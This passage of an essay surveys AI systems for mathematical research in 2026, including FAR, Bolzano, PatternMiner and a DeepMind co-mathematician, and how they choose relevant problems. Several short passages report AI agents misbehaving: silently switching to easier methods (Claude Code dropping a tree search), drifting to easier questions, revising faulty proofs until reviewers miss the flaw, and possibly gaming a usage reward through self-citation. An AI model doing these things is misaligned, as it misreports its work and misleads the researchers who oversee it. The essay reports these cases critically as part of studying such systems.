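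If she is right, a model can answer a relevant question correctly and still provide only part of what made the question relevant. It is too early to tell how much is missing. OpenAI says the disproof of the unit distance conjecture has already inspired further work. Alpöge writes that his proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains simple new ideas, and he expects others to shorten it a great deal. A long proof may contain useful methods that readers haven't yet extracted. Whether anyone extracts them will depend on people reading the proof, or on models that can explain it to them.

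### Which problems fall

Famous problems are not a representative sample of mathematics, and models may be better suited to some kinds of problems than others. In early August, Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by models had been solved with counterexamples. This was true of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and of the two of OpenAI's ten results that he discusses.

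Gowers was careful about what it might mean for models to be especially good at counterexamples, because almost any theorem can be rewritten as one. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Nobody would describe this as refuting the claim "no such N exists" by finding an N, though it logically does so, because nearly all the work is in showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes, and N comes out of the details at the end. Gowers therefore looks for the first variable in a statement that is interesting in some sense, and asks whether the task is to construct it or to prove something about every possible value. Anyone who thinks that models are especially good at counterexamples must also explain why they should be.

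He expected his post to go out of date quickly, and in part it has. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about every zero, rather than refuting it. The October release included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Proofs also outnumbered counterexamples among the sampled conjectures by the third pass. That pass used a stronger model on the harder problems that remained, so it is unclear whether the model or the problems caused the change.

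Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced many more results, given their speed. Two months later, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. But people had supplied those problems too, so the release shows that models can solve problems quickly and gives little evidence about how well they do the work that comes before a problem is posed.

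Counterexamples also make problem substitution easier. Most conjectures claim that something is true of every object of a certain kind. If the author forgets a condition, the claim covers extra objects, any of which may refute it. A proof would have to cover all of them too, so a missing condition usually makes a proof harder. A system that can either prove or refute a conjecture will therefore tend to find missing conditions before it reaches the difficulty that interested the author.

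### How much judgement comes with the problem

Open problems differ in how much human judgement lies behind them. When Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, it had more than a century and a half of mathematics behind it. A conjecture in a recent preprint may have only its authors' opinion behind it, and one in the OEIS has the approval of a volunteer editor. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models, makes this judgement explicit in another collection of open problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that the problems are divided into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

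No model in these tests had to decide which problems were worth solving and then face the consequences of its choice. Gemini came closest when it selected OEIS conjectures, but it chose from a list that people had proposed, and one of the criteria was how well a problem suited automated proof. OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems for its October test and decided which results to publish. A model that could not judge which problems were worth solving could in principle have produced the same 722 manuscripts, as long as it could recognize progress towards a stated goal.

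In the August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced a result that nobody had requested, which is a little evidence that models can do more than work on the problems people supply. But the result also concerned the zeros of the zeta function, and it addressed a question that mathematicians had long worked on. It shows that a model can find a relevant problem closely related to a famous one, which is easier than finding one in an unfamiliar area.

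People may stop sharing open problems as freely. *Mathspocalypse now* reports that some researchers no longer put open conjectures at the end of their papers, so that bots cannot collect them. If this becomes common, models will have fewer problems from people to work on, and systems that search for their own problems will matter more.

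## Proposals for keeping models on useful problems, and their results

A system that searches for its own problems can take them from published papers instead of inventing them. Mathematicians often state conjectures and open questions in their papers, so the model can work on questions that at least one person thought worth writing down. Several teams built systems on this idea in 2026. Others guided models with computed examples or had mathematicians direct the work as it progressed. Developers could also reward models for useful results.

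### Problems from the literature

The users of a system called FAR give it a field of study and leave it to find the problems. Techno-Science describes a trial in combinatorics, the study of arrangements and discrete structures, which FAR's developers know well enough to check the results. FAR searched papers for open questions, tried to answer them, and selected the answers that seemed to deserve a mathematician's attention:

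| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers scanned | 51,110 |
| Papers related to the chosen field | 5,245 |
| Conjectures and possible open problems in those papers | 6,453 |
| Problems left after FAR checked their status | 4,717 |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 |
| Answers selected as interesting | 77 |
| Answers that FAR's developers checked | 15 |

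The status check removed about a quarter of the questions because they no longer seemed to be open. FAR attempted all the rest, and for 22 per cent of them it produced an answer that it presented as new. Other AI agents then checked these answers for mistakes and accepted 57 per cent.

Only the final selection is about relevance, and it discarded 521 of the 598 accepted answers, which is a lot given that every question came from a mathematician's paper. Many of the questions may have been minor, or the answers may have been dull, like the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues found by exploiting a missing condition. The selection may also have discarded good results. To find out, mathematicians would have to rate a mix of discarded and selected answers without knowing which were which.

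FAR's developers checked 15 of its 77 answers, picking ones they found particularly interesting. All 15 were correct, but someone else had obtained one of them a few months earlier, and FAR's searches had missed it. Even if the developers had picked the 15 at random and found no errors, there could still be about a dozen errors among the 77. The trial is therefore good evidence that FAR can find some correct and interesting results, but weaker evidence about the other 62 answers.

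*Bolzano* (2026), a paper about a similar search, has a better check on relevance because the system's developers heard from many of the mathematicians whose questions it had answered. A language model extracted open problems from papers and added the definitions needed to understand each one on its own. The system spent a fixed budget on each problem and kept counterexamples and partial advances as well as complete proofs. It ran GPT-5.5 for four rounds on 1,600 problems from preprints in combinatorics and in data structures and algorithms. The developers estimate 250 promising outcomes and 90 solutions, and say the feedback suggests these estimates are reasonable. For papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, they report only four results, all of which the source papers' authors had verified.

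The person who posed a question is the best judge of whether an answer addresses what they meant, though they may be a less reliable judge of how much anyone else cares. Their judgment is still real-world feedback in the strict sense, and giving it takes a busy mathematician much less time than finding and solving the problem.

A third search covered Banach spaces, a central subject in analysis. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a simple text scan found 42,483 signs of an open problem in 15,666 papers. The system classified 126 of its attempts as full solutions and 211 as partial results. The paper warns that all of these are candidates for inspection, and that a result missing from the references the system checked is not necessarily new. Specialists in Banach spaces still have to decide which results are correct, new and interesting.

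AutoMath is public software that keeps its own queue of open problems and a record of everything it has tried. Its developer stresses that nobody "feeds" it problems. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) presents one of its results. If every pair of 37 points is joined by a red or a blue line, there will always be either 8 red triangles that all share one edge or 10 blue triangles that all share one edge, and 37 is the smallest number of points for which this is true. Specialists like to know exact values of this kind, though a single value reveals little about the general pattern. AutoMath selected a problem that some people care about, but it did so from problems that people had already posed.

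Developers can also use a ready-made collection of problems instead of searching for them. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) lists several, including one that Epoch AI sorted by significance with mathematicians' help. Another, HorizonMath, contains mostly unsolved problems from eight areas of mathematics, with code for checking the answers. A curated collection requires human judgement before a model starts work, whereas FAR assesses interest only after it has an answer. Judging beforehand saves computation but can't take account of the answer, which may be dull even if the question was good.

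*How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* proposes that researchers choose the criteria and an AI use them to rank candidate problems. The AI would scan preprints and databases such as the OEIS for overlooked connections between fields. Shor regarded such connections as the best sign of worthwhile mathematics. The article calls this direction "promising but under-explored".

### Reviewing conjectures before anyone tries to prove them

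All of these searches require someone to state the problem first. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) describes agents that propose new conjectures using a record of how existing theorems build on one another. An AI reviewer examines each conjecture before anyone works on it. The reviewer can search the literature and run computations, but may cite only papers it has opened.

The reviewer first lists its objections, and its decision must follow from them. A single blocking objection means work on the conjecture should stop. If a specific change would fix a major objection, the reviewer must supply the revised statement. It can also reply that it could not check enough to decide, which is sensible because a reviewer that always has to give a verdict will sometimes guess.

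It also scores interest, ambition and the need for new ideas separately, each from 1 to 3. An interest score of 1 means "few would care", while an ambition score of 1 means a routine exercise. Separating these scores makes sense because the reasoning models that Mishra and colleagues tested rated problems as interesting largely when they rated them as difficult. But a model may still base both scores on difficulty. The instructions list what people think a reviewer should consider, but the model still has to judge how many people would care.

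### Conjectures from computed examples

Mathematicians often find conjectures by calculating examples and looking for a pattern. The system PatternMiner automates this. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied it to five problems from a survey Richard Stanley published in 2000. They chose his problems partly because mathematicians widely agree that they are interesting.

Stanley's problems concern numbers that are never negative, although their definitions do not make this obvious. One explanation would be that they count something. The coefficient of xᵏ in (x + 1)ⁿ, for example, is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Several of the problems are to find what a particular family of numbers counts.

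PatternMiner works in a cycle:

1. An agent chooses a prediction task related to the broad question and calculates examples with mathematical software.
2. It trains a small model on the examples, such as a set of decision trees or a small neural network.
3. It examines the trained model to see what its predictions rely on, and turns this into a conjecture.
4. It compares the conjecture with the literature, and asks whether settling it would clarify or rule out anything in active research.
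5. It searches for counterexamples, which it uses to repair the conjecture or to train another model.

The agent can try to prove the conjecture at any point. It can run without people, but it keeps records so that they can follow and redirect its work.

The results of the five studies were mixed:

| Subject | Sessions | Main outcome | Progress on Stanley's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | A theorem about tests for when they are zero, and proofs of two conjectures by other mathematicians | Some information about when they are zero, but not what they count |
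| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | Two known results and a statistical pattern | Very little |
| Row sums of character tables | 33 | A formula for certain families and a fast algorithm | A better way to calculate them, but not what they count |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | Limits on how a related conjecture could fail | Indirect, and OpenAI has since settled the related conjecture |
| Monomial immanants | 32 | A proof that certain coefficients are never negative, for a larger family than before | A partial answer |

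The proofs of other people's conjectures are the best evidence of relevance here. PatternMiner's calculations in a study of Schubert structure constants suggested an inequality. Zeng and colleagues present a proof of this inequality, and the proof also settles two conjectures from a 2026 preprint by Chen and colleagues.

The study of row sums in character tables shows how research can progress without answering the original question. A character table is a grid of whole numbers that summarizes the symmetries of a collection of objects. A row can contain negative numbers, such as 1, −1, 1, but its sum is never negative. Calculating a row sum directly for 100 objects requires adding about 190 million numbers. PatternMiner's method is far faster for some families of rows, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations did not show what the sums count.

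Zeng and colleagues also compared PatternMiner with two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which had one 15-minute attempt at each problem and no such cycle. The OpenAI models often found formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. The researchers suggest that steady feedback from examples might give a model better "research taste". This is possible, but PatternMiner also had far more time and some human guidance, and the researchers say the comparison is not fair.

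A more controlled experiment tested whether looking inside the small model helps. Two agents saw the same predictions from a model trained on Schubert structure constants, and each wrote a mathematical rule. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers swapped part of the model's internal activity between examples. Its rule was right for both examples in 214 of 249 new pairs, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule. The experiment did not test which rule was more interesting.

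### When a change of question is drift

PatternMiner's agents often changed the question. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search the records of the five studies for common patterns, and the most frequent was a shift to a different question, which it found 17 times. It also found 10 cases in which an agent restricted a problem to a smaller class of objects. (The paper prints a total of 13, but its figures for the separate studies add up to 10.)

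Mathematicians do both all the time, so the counts alone are not evidence of drift. A restriction is good practice if the easier case helps with the rest of the problem, as it did in the study of immanants. Mathematicians already had a proof for shapes made of one row and one column that meet at a corner. The agent found that the formula for these shapes needed a negative correction in the next case, and that another part of the formula cancelled it. The same cancellation led to a proof for every shape whose rows below the first have length at most two.

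The restrictions in the study of Schubert structure constants are harder to defend. These numbers count nested spaces, such as a point on a line in a plane, that meet certain conditions. One kind of test uses only some of the dimensions and can often show that a number is zero. The agent searched for zeros that the test would miss unless it kept five dimensions, then six, then seven. Every new example was correct and probably harder to find than the last, but each one added less new information. Zeng and colleagues then told the agent to look for a construction that works for every size, which led to a theorem that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

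That search closely resembles von Neumann's line of least resistance, and people corrected it with a single suggestion. Nobody knows whether the agent would eventually have thought of the general construction. This one episode suggests that a little human direction can be valuable if it comes at the right moment.

In the study of Kronecker coefficients, the agent first asked when the coefficients are zero, then when they are at most 1 or 2, and then which of two coefficients is larger. It ended with a pattern that correctly predicts the larger one in about 99 per cent of comparisons where the pattern is strong. This could lead to further results, since mathematicians have often begun with an unexplained pattern. But Stanley asked what the coefficients count, and it is not clear how the agent's later questions help answer that.

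Each change was a reasonable response to being stuck, but a system that always responds this way will tend to end up with whichever questions its methods can answer. A person who changes the question usually has some idea why the new one matters, or at least remembers the old one and returns to it later. PatternMiner's records make it possible to return to the original objective, because they preserve it and show where the agent left it. Claude Code left no such record when it dropped the tree search from Trehan and Chopra's experiment.

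The five studies do not show whether irrelevant work became more common over time. Zeng and colleagues counted changes of question but did not ask mathematicians to rate early and late sessions. They report that their agents sometimes applied a theorem without noticing conditions stated much earlier in the paper. This is a reading error, not poor judgment about which problems matter, but it could send a long investigation in the wrong direction.

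### Mathematicians who direct the work

Some developers think that people should be involved throughout. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a mathematician works with a group of Gemini agents. Its developers assume that mathematicians often don't know at first exactly what they want to ask, and that much of the research is working that out.

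A project therefore starts with a conversation. In an example session, a user wants to prove upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A coordinating agent asks which variant the user means, and whether they want to prove that a known bound is the best possible or would accept any new bound. It then proposes a research question and several goals, and work begins only after the user approves them.

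The coordinating agent then starts a separate line of work for each goal and passes on the approved question along with the goal. This makes an agent less likely to lose track of the question among its own notes. To stop agents from declaring success too early, the software doesn't let them mark a program as finished until it passes its tests and a reviewing agent accepts it. A report needs the approval of every reviewer.

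When the search in the sofa example proves too slow, the agent gets stuck under these rules, so it reports the failure to the user and asks for a better way to narrow the search. The co-mathematician's agents therefore have less opportunity than Claude Code had to switch to an easier method without saying so, though the rules only help if the reviewer notices the switch.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. You can describe a group by listing some basic elements and the relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a description with finitely many relations such that removing any one relation would make the group infinite.

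One agent found a general way to produce descriptions without this property. It noted that this did not settle the problem, because a group has many descriptions, but stopped there with a sharper conjecture. During the review, another agent identified a method that might prove the original statement, and the first agent switched to it. A reviewer then found a gap in the proof. Lackenby read the criticism, saw how to fill the gap, and completed the proof, which showed that the answer to the problem is yes.

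This case partly supports the view that models can correct themselves, because when one agent was going to stop at a related result, another brought it back to the original problem. But Lackenby had supplied that fixed problem, and the proof still needed his help. He thinks the system works best for users who know the area, and he sees little point in having it solve a problem he knows nothing about.

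Gergely Bérczi gave the system a note with background, conjectures and suggestions from his earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve. An agent calculated some examples and found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed true for larger n. It changed the conjecture to exclude the two small cases and looked for a proof, whereas the models in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* stopped with a counterexample. The system produced proposed proofs of two of his conjectures, and mathematicians are still checking the details.

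A third user, Semon Rezchikov, needed a technical result for his own research and got a proof that essentially settled the question. He also valued the system's help in seeing quickly that another approach was a dead end, a benefit that a count of theorems would not include. He said he could easily have spent a week on that approach, "but instead I just moved on."

The developers selected these successes, and they say that other users found the system less effective. They also tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, which was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, had solved 19 per cent. The result is evidence that organizing a model's work helps it to solve a given problem, though the system also used more computation. Each project's only goal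 was to solve its problem, and nobody directed the agents during the test, so the result does not measure the benefit of involving a mathematician.

When the agents work alone for a long time, they can fail in ways that look like drift. If a writing agent and a reviewing agent cannot agree, they may keep revising and rejecting forever, with more and more invented material in their reasoning. Users have learned to recognize this and to trust the results less. In other cases, the writer revises a faulty argument until the reviewer can no longer find the fault. Zheng and colleagues say the second problem is relatively rare and give no figures for either. Both problems concern correctness, but they suggest that adding AI reviewers is not always a substitute for outside feedback.

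Zheng and colleagues also say that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do next when the work runs into an unexpected difficulty. They think AI reviewers are good at finding algebraic slips and missing citations but cannot yet judge a paper's depth or significance. The co-mathematician therefore leaves most decisions about relevance to its users. This is probably the most reliable way to keep a model on useful problems, but it limits the number of projects to what experts have time to direct.

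### Training on records of research

Training models on how mathematicians make these decisions could reduce the need for experts. Published papers are of limited help because, as Zheng and colleagues note, mathematicians have traditionally kept much of their daily work out of public view.

The newer systems record some of this work. The co-mathematician keeps its failed attempts, and PatternMiner's records show when people redirected the agent. A training example could pair the state of a project just before a mathematician stepped in with the instruction they gave the agent, and the model would learn to predict that instruction. The episode with the five, six and seven dimensions would be a good example because it contains both the unproductive search and the suggestion that ended it.

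Neither system uses its records in this way. The co-mathematician runs on standard commercial models without special training, and PatternMiner works with an ordinary coding agent. So neither has produced results showing whether such training would improve a model's taste.

The records come from only a few projects, but a model would need examples from many fields. They also contain far more decisions by AI agents than by mathematicians, so a developer would have to be careful not to teach a model to imitate the agents' unproductive searches. A mathematician may also be unable to explain why one direction seemed better than another because, as Poincaré observed, people feel such rules rather than formulate them. A model could still learn from the choices alone, but it would need many more of them.

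### Who should choose the direction

FAR and similar systems use existing open problems as a guide to what matters. Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams rejects the idea behind this approach in The Washington Post (2026). She says some people imagine there is "a box of conjectures out there" and that mathematicians simply take one out and try to prove it.

Kasirzadeh (2026) makes a similar distinction in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*. In what she calls the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone solves the major problems that people have listed. In her generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. If she is right that mathematics is open-ended, a system that solved every problem in every existing paper would still need people to help decide what to do next.

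Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that the aim is to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and that mathematicians decide together what counts as high quality. Their answer has changed a great deal over time. He points out that if the goal were to prove theorems, it would be trivial to automate, because a computer could apply the rules of deduction to the axioms forever. It could also solve open problems endlessly by first conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order.

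Litt then imagines a much better machine that can identify what mathematicians find interesting, answer their most pressing questions and pose more fundamental ones. This machine would not drift from relevant mathematics. He thinks people would still be needed, because its answers alone would not give anyone an understanding of mathematics. Collas (2026) agrees in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing theorems as the residue of mathematical work and human understanding as its real product.

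These arguments leave open how long a model could work alone. If mathematicians decide what is relevant, a model can still learn to predict their decisions, as a good research student does. But their interests change, and may change quickly if models are solving hundreds of open problems. A model that predicted those interests well at the start of a long project could be working on questions that no longer interest mathematicians by the end. It would need updates from the mathematical community, though perhaps only occasionally.

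Litt accepts that AI systems are arguably worse than people at asking questions and building theories, and Epoch AI says that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics have so far applied known techniques. But Litt thinks it would be unwise to redesign the mathematics profession around these weaknesses, because models improve much faster than universities adapt. The same caution applies to systems like the co-mathematician, in which people direct the work. If they do so only because models have poor judgement, their role may not last, but wanting to understand the result would give them a reason to stay involved however good the models become.

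### Rewarding results for being useful

A developer could also let a model choose its own problems and reward it when other people use its results. Formal libraries make such use easier to measure, since a program can find every proof that relies on a given theorem. The reward would have to count only uses in other people's proofs, because otherwise the model could raise its score by using its own results.

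How much a piece of mathematics is used may be a better guide to its value for definitions than for theorems. Gangloff found this pattern in Mathlib, and the mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own career. He left what he considers his brightest idea online as a preprint and never published it in a journal. He thinks its real innovation was the language that made the theorem possible, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. One of those definitions later helped him solve a classical problem in his field. Other mathematicians used the language in a 700-page book, and dozens of papers have cited the preprint.

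A system that rewarded only new theorems would have given no reward for the most useful part of this work. Rewarding results for their later use would eventually have included it, but training can't depend on a signal that takes years to arrive. If developers count only uses within a few weeks, they will favour results that are easy to apply at once, such as convenient lemmas. Those results are useful, but such a scheme would have given very little reward to group theory, which took about a century to become important in physics.

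Algorithms give a quicker signal, because a program can time them. Systems like AlphaEvolve have already found better algorithms this way. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on a range of problems, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have got any one of their results after a few months of work. But one system can make small, measurable improvements in many areas in much less time.

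Someone still has to choose the measure. OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication had no known practical speed-up, so a reward based on running time would have been zero, while one based on the theoretical number of steps would have been very high. Mathematicians had good reason to care about the result anyway, so a developer who rewarded only practical speed would have discouraged relevant work. A developer could reserve some computation for problems with no foreseeable use, but would then need another way to choose among them.
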